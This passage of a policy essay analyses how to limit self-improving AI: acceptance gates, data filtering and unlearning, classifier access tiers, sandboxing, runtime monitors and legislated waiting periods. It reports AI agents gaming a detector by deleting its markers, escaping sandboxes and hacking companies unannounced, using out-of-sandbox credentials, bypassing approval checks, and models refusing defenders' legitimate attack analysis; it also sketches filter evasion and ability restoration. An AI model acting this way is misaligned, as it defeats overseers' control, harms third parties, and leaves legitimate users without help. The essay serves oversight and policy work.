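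If the capacity is finite, a classical result limits the gap between measured and true error for every predictor in the set at once, and the gap shrinks as the number of examples grows. If the capacity is infinite, then for any number of examples there is a larger group of points that the set can label in every possible way, so the examples the learner has seen from that group don't narrow down the labels of the rest.

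Limiting the capacity of each version separately isn't enough. Every version could be a single fixed rule, which has a capacity of zero, while the collection of rules the agent might switch to has unlimited capacity.

Wang and colleagues turn the theorem into a "Two-Gate" rule. The gate accepts a change only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. **Validation margin.** On a held-out set of examples, the new version's error is lower than the current version's by at least 2ε + τ.
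2. **Capacity cap.** The new version belongs to a family, fixed in advance, whose capacity is at most K.

Here ε is the largest gap between measured and true error that any member of the family is likely to have. It appears twice because the current version may be better than it looks while the new one is worse than it looks. The other term, τ, is the smallest real improvement worth accepting.

With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ, which limits the number of changes. If an agent starts with an error of 30%, the best version in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is 2 percentage points, the gate can accept at most ten changes. The risk of a false acceptance doesn't build up as it did in the 63% example, because ε covers the whole family from the start. The gate can reuse the same examples, as long as nobody chose the family or the thresholds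 after looking at the results.

The guarantee can require an enormous test. Suppose an agent may write up to 1,000 characters of its own code, at 8 bits each, and everything else stays frozen. It then has at most 2^8000 possible versions. For a finite family like this, a standard formula gives the number of test tasks needed to bring every version's measured error within 5 points of its true error, with 95% confidence:

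(8,000 × ln 2 + ln 40) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 1.1 million

Even then, ε is 5 points, so a new version would have to beat the current one by at least 10 points. If the agent could rewrite all the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits per weight, the formula would require about 67 trillion tasks. These are worst-case figures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do far better on new examples than such bounds suggest, but argue that a system able to keep expanding what it can represent shouldn't rely on that alone.

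The assumption about data may also fail, because a self-improving agent often gathers its own examples and the tasks it attempts change as its abilities do. Its examples are therefore unlikely to come independently from one distribution. The agent must also be unable to weaken the gate. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate impossible to change, enforcing it from outside, or requiring any change to it to pass the same kind of check, but they don't claim to have solved the problem of how to protect the last gate. Wu and colleagues keep the test, its data and the record of spent budget in a protected layer that proposals can't rewrite.

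### Proposals that depend on the gate's decision

A gate can fail even with unlimited data. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) treats the current agent, each proposed replacement and the gate as computer programs. The gate must always finish and return a decision. Each agent has a true score, which depends on what it would eventually do, however long that takes. The team proved that no gate can judge all possible proposals correctly, accepting every genuine improvement and rejecting everything else.

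To see why, suppose that such a perfect gate exists and that the current agent has a score of 0. Someone writes a candidate that runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite of what the gate expects:

- If the gate accepts it, the candidate gives the wrong answer and scores 0, so it is no improvement.
- If the gate rejects it, the candidate gives the right answer and scores 1, so it is an improvement.

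The gate is wrong either way. The candidate exists because a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code like this.

The team considered several ways around the problem. Requiring the gate only to find one improvement in any list of proposals that contains one is an easier task, but a similar candidate defeats it. Making the gate random doesn't help, because a program could simulate every possible sequence of coin flips and so turn it into an ordinary gate. Keeping the gate secret makes a defeating candidate harder to find, but one still exists, and the system proposing changes may learn to predict the gate from past decisions. A gate that demands proofs, as the Gödel machine does, can avoid false acceptances but will miss infinitely many improvements. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, so it leaves open how well people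 would do.

The impossibility disappears if the score counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps and the gate considers only a fixed number of proposals. The gate can then run every candidate up to the time limit and compare the results. The self-referring candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes longer than the limit allows. AI developers already routinely use timeouts and finite lists of candidates, so this version is much closer to real practice.

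But the gate's decisions are then correct only for the score it measures, and Moser and colleagues show that this score can rise while the true one falls. Suppose an agent can solve all ten tasks on a test, but too slowly to meet the time limit, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each change makes it fast at one task and unable to do another. After five changes, it solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five, so its measured score has risen from 0 to 5 while its true score has fallen from 10 to 5. The gate correctly accepted every change, because each one raised the measured score. The example does not depend on self-reference or any attempt to cheat.

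The reverse is more worrying for a limit on dangerous ability. Suppose an agent starts with five quick attacks that work, and each change removes one of them but adds two slow ones. After five changes, a test with a short time limit would show its ability falling from 5 to 0, although it had doubled to 10.

### What a regulator can use

The capacity in Wang and colleagues' theorem is different from ability in a restricted domain. A single fixed program that breaks a widely used cipher has a VC dimension of zero, because it is only one rule. A family of programs for recognising birds in photographs could have a VC dimension in the millions and be harmless. A capacity cap makes test results more trustworthy, but it doesn't by itself prevent a system from becoming capable at weapons biology or hacking. Neither does the validation margin, which requires improvement but sets no upper limit.

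A regulator could reuse the method to enforce an upper limit, though. The gate would measure a restricted ability on held-out tasks and accept a change only if the score plus ε stayed below the limit. The bound covers every version in the family, so it works for a maximum as well as a minimum. Testing would still have its usual problems, especially that the tasks can miss abilities the system has.

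The impossibility theorems are weaker obstacles to regulation than they may appear, because they concern unlimited sequences of changes or every program that anyone could write, and a regulator doesn't have to permit either. Suppose a system may change only ten settings, each of which is on or off. It has 1,024 possible versions, and testers could check all of them before approving any. With 30 settings there are more than a billion versions, and checking them all is no longer practical. A cap on the number of changes also helps. If the system may propose only 50 changes a year, a gate that accepts 0.1% of bad changes has at most a 5% chance of letting one through that year. Developers will object, with some justification, that restrictions this tight exclude most of what makes self-modification useful.

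A regulator learns little from the false acceptance rate for a single change if the rules permit many changes. The developer should have to state the total risk over the system's lifetime and record every attempted change, including failed ones. Wu and colleagues warn that a restart must not reset the count unnoticed. If a developer began a new 1.6% risk budget every month, the risk over a year could reach about 18%.

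Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the gate's regular test short and occasionally repeating it with a larger time budget, which would reveal the slow attacks in the example. An agent that regularly gets one hour per task might get 20 hours in a monthly test. If the monthly test finds an ability above the limit, the developer may have to undo a month of changes, so it needs to keep the earlier versions. It is unclear how often to run the longer test, because nobody has worked out how quickly the two scores can diverge when the system proposing changes adapts to the schedule.

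## Guardrails that hold a running system inside its limits

A gate only controls whether a change takes effect. The system keeps running between gate decisions, so developers also need guardrails to hold it within its limits. They can apply these when they choose the training data, after training, or when a request arrives, or they can build them into the computers around the system. Some guardrails remove an ability, and the rest only block its use.

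If a model's training leaves out some piece of virology, the model can't explain it, but a system that can train itself may learn it later. A filter that blocks virology questions leaves the knowledge in the weights, so a system that can edit the filter can restore access without learning anything new. Either guardrail can work on a self-modifying system only if the system can't change what the guardrail depends on.

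### Leaving material out of the training data

Developers' earliest chance to keep a model from gaining an ability is before training, when they can search the training data for restricted material and delete it.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested this on models that learn to fill in hidden parts of a protein's sequence, much as a language model learns to predict words. Developers usually release such models openly, and someone could misuse them to help design a dangerous pathogen. The team, which included several AISI researchers, trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on a full set of proteins and others on sets without viral proteins.

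Filtering worked, and it worked better in the larger models. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their predicted effect on a protein, and the team scored the rankings against laboratory measurements, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by only 0.071. On other proteins, both rose by about 0.23. Filtering therefore removed almost two-thirds of the gain from scale on viral proteins and practically none of the gain on others. But most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and on some other families the filtered model did almost as well as the unfiltered one.

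The team then trained the filtered models on the proteins they had left out. Even the largest model regained its lost performance after 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a common AI chip, at a cost of $47 to $79. The original training took about 5.7 × 10^21 operations, by the rule of thumb for training compute. Restoring the ability took at most 2.4 × 10^19, or 0.4% of that. The cost rose with model size, so it might be much higher for a frontier model, but the largest model tested, at 3 billion parameters, is too small to show whether it would be.

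Results for language models look better at first. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained without text on dual-use biology. Their general abilities didn't suffer, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training meant to teach them the missing material. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such training run on a model with 6.9 billion parameters would cost about $50 if a suitable dataset were available. For many people, the dataset and the skill to use it would be bigger obstacles than the money.

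These obstacles may be smaller for a self-improving system, which could be good at training models and finding data. It would need permission to change its weights, some computing time and access to the missing material. It might not have to retrain at all, because an agent with an internet connection can look up a fact when it needs it or ask another model trained on unfiltered data.

Filtering also works only if someone can identify the material that produces the ability, which is plausible for viral proteins. But Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general training, and removing all of that would leave the developer with a model of little commercial value.

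### Removing an ability after training

Unlearning is an attempt to remove an ability from a trained model. A typical method trains the model to produce useless output on restricted material, or scrambles its internal processing of that material, while also training it on ordinary text to preserve its other abilities. Unlearning is much cheaper than training a new model on filtered data, and developers can use it on an ability they didn't expect.

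It is also much easier to undo. Maiwald and colleagues summarise earlier work in which a few hundred steps of training restored the lost ability. In some cases, a cleverly worded prompt alone was enough.

| Method | Model | What restored the ability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Protein model, 3 billion parameters | 12 to 20 hours on one H100 | $47 to $79 |
| Data filtering | Language model, 6.9 billion parameters | Up to 10,000 training steps | About $50 |
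| Unlearning | Various language models | A few hundred training steps, or a prompt | Negligible |

If a model had lost the knowledge, it should need about as much training to regain it as a model that never had it. It needs hundreds of steps rather than thousands, which suggests that unlearning mostly hides knowledge. A regulator could therefore count an ability as removed only if a skilled team with the right data needed more than a stated amount of computation to restore it.

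A self-modifying system could cross that line by accident. If a few hundred training steps are enough, an agent that fine-tunes itself on its own legitimate biology work might recover some of the ability its developer had suppressed. The developer would have to test for that ability after every round of training.

In a newer technique, developers steer the knowledge behind a dual-use ability into a small, known part of the model's parameters during training, and can then remove that part before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that one training run then yields two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

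Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, during training, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.2's gains in skills that could speed up AI development, such as optimising code for AI chips and improving model architectures. The model ended up roughly level with Opus 5.5 in those skills, while related abilities such as agentic coding were unaffected. This is encouraging because abilities tend strongly to rise together.

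However, the limit applies to the model customers get. Zvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR had tested an earlier version that was stronger at AI research than the released one. He suspects that Anthropic weakened the release partly to stay under its own threshold for AI that builds AI. Whatever the motive, Anthropic builds its next models in-house, where it has had stronger versions to work with.

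### One model with two envelopes

A developer can leave an ability in a model and control who can use it. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

When someone sends Fable a request, programs called classifiers estimate whether it falls into a blocked category, such as writing code to exploit a software flaw or doing most kinds of biology research. If they flag it, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology). Mythos users get looser safeguards in their own field. Anthropic's enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.2 through a product that scans code for flaws, even if they haven't joined the verification programme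 for cybersecurity.

The capability limit here applies to each customer's access rather than to the model itself, so the same weights can be within the limit for one customer and outside it for another. In the restricted domain, an ordinary user gets the abilities of Opus 4.8 when the classifier works and those of Mythos when it fails. Testing only Fable shows a regulator how well the filter works. To find out what capabilities a failure would expose, the regulator also has to test Mythos.

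The company can also move the boundary without retraining the model. At launch in June, the safeguards on Fable 5 triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than before, partly because the new safeguards let Fable look for software flaws, though not write exploits for them. Version 5.2 then cut cybersecurity blocks by about 60% again. If the two figures are comparable, the cybersecurity filters now step in about a sixth as often as in June (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). Anthropic considers the latest safeguards as robust as the previous ones, but a rule that required approval only for changes to a model's weights would not have covered these adjustments.

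Filters have failed in practice. Shortly after the June launch, researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards and the US government imposed export controls. news.at's *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei* reports that Anthropic suspended access to both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. In later tests of version 5.1, which included attempts by outside organisations, Anthropic found no evidence of a critical bypass of the cybersecurity safeguards.

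Even a good filter is weak against someone who can keep trying. Suppose it misses 2% of restricted requests and a user rewords the same request 50 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

If the company closes the account at the fifth blocked request, the chance falls to about 10%. That is a good reason to monitor patterns across requests, as Anthropic does. But a user with ten accounts brings the chance back to 64%, and Anthropic describes groups that use thousands of fake accounts to copy its models' abilities.

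Stricter filters also block defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Claude Opus and Fable. The models refused because their guardrails treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face turned to a model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead. Vetted access is meant to solve this problem, but a company under attack can't wait for its application to be approved.

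Users know when Fable passes a cybersecurity request to a weaker model. But in June, Anthropic said in the system card for Fable 5 that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier models, such as designing AI chips or the software for large training runs, without notifying users (quoted in Willison, 2026). Secrecy makes the filter harder to probe, but an outside researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or Anthropic has limited it.

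An agent that uses Fable over the internet can't edit the classifiers, which run on Anthropic's computers, but it could still adapt to them. In a loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, an edit that happened to keep requests from going to the weaker model would raise the agent's score, so the agent and its descendants would be more likely to become parents in later rounds. The loop could therefore favor agents that avoid the filter, even if no one, including the agent, intended it. If the system runs on its own copy of the weights, the classifier is a separate program that someone can delete.

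### Isolation, and the escapes of summer 2026

The remaining guardrails are outside the system. Developers have to decide which files, networks and programs it can't reach or change. A side experiment by Zhang and colleagues with the Darwin Gödel Machine shows how hard that is.

The team wanted to reduce a fault in which agents claim to have run tools they never ran. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detection program looked for, despite instructions to leave them alone. It could do this because the program was outside the agent's code but relied on markers inside it, so a guardrail needs to protect its inputs as well as its own code.

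The OpenAI models that escaped in July 2026 were trying to cheat on their evaluation. Semafor's *Anthropic says its AI model hacked three companies* reports that the agents got into at least five companies. More than 1,200 agents took part, according to a National Law Review commentary, and none alerted a researcher. OpenAI didn't notice until one of the targets began tracking the attack.

Anthropic then checked 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and only at that point discovered three break-ins by its own models, the first from April. Because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that set them up, the test environments were connected to the internet, so the models hadn't defeated the isolation. They wrongly treated real systems as part of the exercise.

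Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but this rate is a poor guide to what models do when the isolation fails. It counts runs in which the model couldn't reach the internet and so had no chance to attack anyone through it. It would be more useful to divide the incidents by the number of runs in which a model could get out.

Anthropic's kind of mistake is easier to prevent, because an automatic check could try to reach the internet before each run and cancel the run if it succeeded. OpenAI's environment failed because the models were good enough to find a weakness that the company didn't know about, which a check for known mistakes wouldn't have caught. Isolation therefore gets weaker as a self-improving system gets better at hacking, even if nobody changes the sandbox.

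Detection was slow in both cases. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face happened within hours, while Anthropic's earliest breach stayed hidden for about three months. At its usual pace, the Darwin Gödel Machine would complete more than 500 rounds in that time. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told the reporters that Anthropic found its hacks because it started looking, and that nobody knows how widespread autonomous hacking is. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty these incidents created.

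Developers can also train models to stay inside their sandbox. In more than 1,800 test scenarios, Anthropic gave models a deliberately weakened sandbox and tasks that they mostly couldn't finish without leaving it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. That's a large improvement in five months, but 3.1% is still high for a system that works all day. At that rate, a model given 100 similar tasks would have about a 96% chance of leaving the sandbox at least once, if the tasks were independent.

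The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model, which makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Good conduct also depends on a model's weights, which retraining changes. A system that retrains itself to score higher on hard tasks might lose some of that conduct, since leaving the sandbox was often the only way to succeed.

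Semafor argues that confinement is irrelevant because most commercial AI is online. That is a fair objection to relying on sandboxes for products, but it applies less to a self-improvement loop, which a developer can often run offline with copies of the software and papers it needs. Isolation would slow the work, particularly if the agents often needed something that nobody had copied.

Limits on computing power can protect the other guardrails. The filtered protein model needed at least 12 hours on one chip to recover its ability, so an agent with a total allowance of five hours couldn't have restored all of it this way. The allowance has to cover the system's lifetime, because an agent given five hours a day would have enough by the third day. The limit also depends on an accurate estimate of how much computing time recovery takes, and a system that found a more efficient training method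 would need less.

### A simple controller that takes over

Aviation engineers use a method called runtime assurance when a controller is too complex to verify. They let it fly the aircraft but add two simpler parts that they can verify. A monitor measures how close the aircraft is to its limits, and a backup controller takes over when it gets too close. F-16 fighters carry a version that takes over from the human pilot. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot doesn't react, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

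The monitor has to act early enough for the recovery to work. Suppose an aircraft is losing 100 metres of height a second, the recovery uses up 400 metres, and the monitor needs half a second to react. The backup then has to take over at

400 + 100 × 0.5 = 450 metres

This method requires knowing how quickly the complex controller can bring the aircraft to the limit, but not understanding how the controller works. That makes the method attractive for language-model agents, which nobody can verify either.

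An agent's monitor would need a quantity as easy to measure as height, such as money spent, computing time used, or connections to machines that aren't on an approved list. Ability in a restricted domain is much harder to measure, because a test can take 15 hours. Suppose the limit is a score of 60% on a hacking test, and the system can gain up to 5 points in each four-hour round. If it keeps changing during a 15-hour test, it could gain nearly 20 points before the result arrives, so the backup would have to take over at about 40%. If the system pauses for each result, the backup doesn't have to take over until 55%, but each round then takes 19 hours instead of four.

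The backup must also be safe in whatever situation it takes over. Engineers can usually halt a coding agent, unlike an aircraft in mid-air, but this works badly if the agent is halfway through changing a hospital's records or has already started copies of itself on other machines. A self-modifying system could instead return to its last approved version, with its original weights and tools. Engineers can't verify that version as they would a backup flight controller, because it is as complex as the one it replaces, but testers have at least measured what it can do.

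A person may be too slow to stop a running system in time. OpenAI's agents needed only hours, and nobody at the company knew there was anything to pause. The National Law Review commentary proposes that each firm name a senior person with the authority to pause a highly autonomous system, and that firms require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor. The senior person would be well placed to decide whether a halted system should restart.

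The hardest condition to meet is that the complex system must not interfere with the monitor. Aircraft engineers mostly worry about accidental faults because an autopilot has no skill at attacking the computer next to it, but an AI agent may be very good at such attacks. Anthropic reports that in tests, Mythos 5.1 still sometimes got around approval steps and the automatic checks on its actions. Runtime assurance would require something close to Zhang and colleagues' idea of a part that can halt the rest of the system and that the system can't modify. This part should probably run on separate hardware, be able to cut the agent's network connection on its own, and rely on records that the agent can't write to.

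Claude now writes more than 90% of the changes to Anthropic's core code, news.at reports, so by default a system like the one being monitored would also write much of the monitor's code. Developers could instead write the monitor by hand and keep it small enough for a few engineers to read in full. They would also have to maintain it by hand, because each update the system wrote would give it another chance to change its own guardrail.

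## Limiting the speed of self-improvement

Regulators who can't say which capabilities are safe can still limit how quickly AI systems gain them. They could, for example, cap the yearly rise in some measured ability or make developers wait before using a new model to build the next one. Capability would keep rising, but people would have more time to test each model and build safeguards before its successor appears. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers should slow capability growth so that risk prevention can keep up.

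Unlike a fixed limit, a cap on speed doesn't restrict how capable a system can eventually become. An ability that may grow by 20% a year can double in less than four years and then keep doubling. The cap helps only if somebody uses the extra time well.

### The SAFE AI Act

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act is a discussion draft from US House members Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development and recursive self-improvement.

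Under the draft, CAISI could require each company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. It could also require companies to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Since companies would set the limits themselves, much of their effect depends on whether CAISI could reject limits that are too loose.

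The legislation outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law. In the statement, Jacobs describes this as targeted authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties.

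Most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would take effect in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for building an AI researcher. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber tasks the best models can complete would grow about 14-fold during the delay. The emergency power wouldn't fill the gap very well, because rapid progress can be dangerous even if no single model poses an immediate danger.

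Some delay is reasonable, since CAISI would have to hire evaluators and design tests. But a rule based only on the number of days needs much less preparation than one based on growth in capability, so it could start sooner.

California may also limit recursive self-improvement. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that recommendations Governor Gavin Newsom released in November include a power to cap its development and use.

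### What growth would be measured in

There is no agreed unit for measuring how fast AI capability grows. *Being Against Handoverism*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, discusses the computer scientist Boaz Barak's plan for keeping AI under human control. Zvi says the plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, but that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or implement one.

Regulators could measure the speed of progress with test scores, but a score can't go above 100%, so progress seems to slow as models approach the top. An index that combines many tests partly avoids this problem, but the result still depends on the method of analysis. Reasonable analyses of Anthropic's index scores found that its progress had sped up by a factor of anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. A company facing a cap of 2 would want the regulator to use an analysis that put it below the cap.

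Task length has no maximum, so a rule could allow the length of the tasks an AI can complete to double, say, once a year. Testers would then need longer and longer tasks. To show that a task takes a skilled person 200 hours, at least one skilled person, and probably several, must work on it for about that long.

According to Parekh (2026), in an industry newsletter instalment titled *AI*, Amodei credits OpenAI with a new yardstick for capability based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to measure and changes smoothly. But an agent with better tools can do much more without getting any better at predicting text, so a limit based on perplexity would miss most of the gains self-modifying agents have made so far.

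The draft's alternative is to limit inputs such as computing power, which inspectors can check more easily. But if a rule lets a company double its training compute each year, and better methods make each unit of compute three times as productive over the same year, the result is equivalent to a sixfold increase in compute, even though the company has kept to the rule. The faster AI finds better methods, the more the effective increase exceeds the permitted one.

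A general measure can also hide a jump in one field. OpenAI's models went from never solving AISI's hardest hacking test to always solving it within months, but their average ability might have risen too little to exceed a cap. A regulator could set a separate cap for each restricted domain, but would then need a good test for each one.

The effect of a growth cap also depends on whose growth it limits. Suppose the leading company scores 100 on an open-ended index and a rival scores 60. If each may grow by 20% a year, they reach 120 and 72 after one year, so the leader's advantage grows from 40 points to 48 and the rival can't legally catch up. If the cap applies only to the best model in the industry, the rival can catch up, but more companies then reach the frontier.

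### Amodei's waiting period

A waiting period avoids much of this trouble because days are easy to count. Amodei proposed one on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines five principles for legislation. Three cover risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the companies, and the other two cover speed.

Under the first of these, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future frontier models. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary with a fairly detailed summary, reports that an agency could extend the wait substantially and that there would probably be narrow exceptions for alignment, security and safety work. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away.

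The wait restricts only the model's use in AI research, so a developer could presumably release it to customers in the meantime. The law would then have to stop rivals from buying access and using the model for their own AI research before the wait ends.

A law would also have to define "significantly more capable". Otherwise, a company that improved its models in small steps could argue that no single model had started the clock. The law would need to specify when the clock starts, too, because developers train models in stages and can use intermediate versions. A company could therefore get part of the benefit before training officially ends.

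Amodei's other proposal for limiting speed sets no fixed length for a delay. An agency would set capability thresholds and safety and security requirements, and would block the training or deployment of any model that passed a threshold without meeting the requirements. Hot Air reports that he prefers this to caps on compute, and that the agency could act without showing an imminent risk.

Suppose the agency let a company train a model that could run a week-long research project alone only if the company's monitors caught at least 95% of deliberately planted sabotage. A company whose monitors caught 80% would have to improve them first, whether that took three months or three years. Capability could then grow only as fast as safety did. The agency would face the hard task of deciding how much safety is enough. It would also have to predict before training whether a model was likely to reach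 that level of capability, using only the planned compute and the record of earlier models. Such predictions work tolerably well for general ability but would have failed for Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill.

Anthropic is trying a shorter wait. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on security, alignment and safety can go ahead once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says the company may lengthen it.

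Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted the delay, and that the company will extend it if safety and security haven't improved enough by then. Dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that make models more capable, have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following. These steps may slow Anthropic more than the 14-day wait does, but they depend on management decisions that would be hard to write into law.

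### How much a wait slows the loop

Let D be the number of days it takes to build a new generation once the developer can use its latest model, and let W be the wait. If work on the next generation stops during the wait, the number of generations in a year is

365 / (D + W)

The table uses 14 days, as in Anthropic's trial, and 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range.

| Days to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
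|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 4.3 |

The wait slows self-improvement most when each generation is quick to build. A 75-day wait cuts the number of generations by 56% when each takes 60 days to build, and by 88% when each takes 10. Even if building took no time, a 75-day wait would allow at most 4.9 generations a year, and a 14-day wait at most 26. Because this maximum depends only on the wait, a regulator wouldn't have to predict how fast AI research might become.

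If developers had to wait before using a new model, they would carry on with the previous one, which they are already allowed to use. Suppose research with the previous model runs at 80% of the speed it would have with the new one, and a generation takes 60 days to build with the new model. In a 14-day wait, the previous model would do 14 × 0.8 = 11.2 days' worth of that work. The new model would do the remaining 48.8, so the generation would take 62.8 days, rather than the 74 it would take if work stopped during the wait. With a 75-day wait, the previous model would finish the whole job in 60 / 0.8 = 75 days, just as the wait ended.

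| Days to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 28.6 | 16.9 |

A 75-day wait now reduces the slower loop's speed by only 20%. It reduces the faster loop's speed by 54%, because developers always have to work with a model three or four generations old. But the wait no longer sets a fixed maximum speed, and it would have even less effect if the difference between generations were smaller than I've assumed.

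A more detailed simulation gave a similar result. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the latest takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Takeoff models estimate how quickly AI might improve as it does more of the research. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

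Gould and Bostock's exact figures depend on a simulation of something nobody has observed, but the reason they give is convincing. If superintelligence were eight generations away and work actually stopped during every wait, a 60-day wait would delay it by 480 days. Amodei wrote in September that pacing could greatly reduce the risk if it gained even a year or two. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would gain less than that.

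Both tables omit other factors that could weaken a wait. A company limited to three generations a year might make each one a bigger step. An agent can also improve without a new model. The Darwin Gödel Machine's language model stayed frozen throughout, so a wait on new models wouldn't have stopped any round of its changes. And a 14-day wait wouldn't slow a developer that already tests each new model for two weeks before using it widely.

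### What counts as safety work

During the wait, exempting safety research gives safety teams a better model than capability teams have. That is an advantage, but the exemption also gives a company a reason to describe its work as safety research. Anthropic's rule depends on the aim of the research, which is hard for an outsider to check. Here is how the rule might apply to five projects.

| Project | Why it might be safety work | Why it might be capability work | Sensible treatment |
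|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability tool, which shows how a model reaches its answers | It can reveal hidden goals or deception | It can show engineers why a model fails at mathematics | Exempt, if the training teams don't get the results during the wait |
| Faster training method | Safety teams could run more experiments | It makes the next model cheaper or better | Not exempt |
| Monitoring classifier, which flags suspicious actions by agents | It catches misbehaviour | Its scores could help select training data | Exempt |
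| Training for honesty | The model admits mistakes and uncertainty | An agent that reports failed tests accurately is also a better programmer | Exempt for experiments on existing models only |
| Debugging agent | It can fix security flaws | It can fix the code that trains the next model | Depends on which code it works on |

The debugging agent is the most useful case for someone writing a rule. It does nearly the same thing whether it works on monitoring systems or on code that trains a frontier model, and its developer may sincerely want it for both. A rule could list the places where the new model's work may be used during the wait, such as monitoring systems and access controls, and keep it out of anything that trains a frontier model. This is easier to enforce than a rule about the developer's aims, because an inspector can see which code the agent changed.

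A waiting period would slow safety work such as honesty training. Researchers could try a method on existing models, but they couldn't use the new model to help train the next one to be honest. A 14-day delay would do little harm. If an agency extended the wait to a year, the rule would hold back some of the most valuable safety work, and the agency would probably need to approve exceptions one by one.

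A more awkward problem is that the exemption lets the new model work on monitoring and security, the systems meant to catch it if it misbehaves. It does so in the days after training, when people know least about the model. A model trying to escape human control could use this work to weaken those systems. Anthropic's condition that the company must first clear the model for internal use helps if the check is thorough. It would be safer still to let the new model look for flaws in the monitoring system but have people or an older model write the fixes.

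### Objections

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic keeps its promise, because only the company knows when training ended and it decides for itself which work counts as safety. Anthropic had told investors in October that it was delaying a pretraining run by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule probably did change, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but nobody outside the company saw the original one.

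This is a good objection to a voluntary wait, but a law could require companies to register the date training ends and record which team sent each request to the new model. An evaluator could then search these records for requests from the capability teams. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would give the government a closer look at AI's role in building new models.

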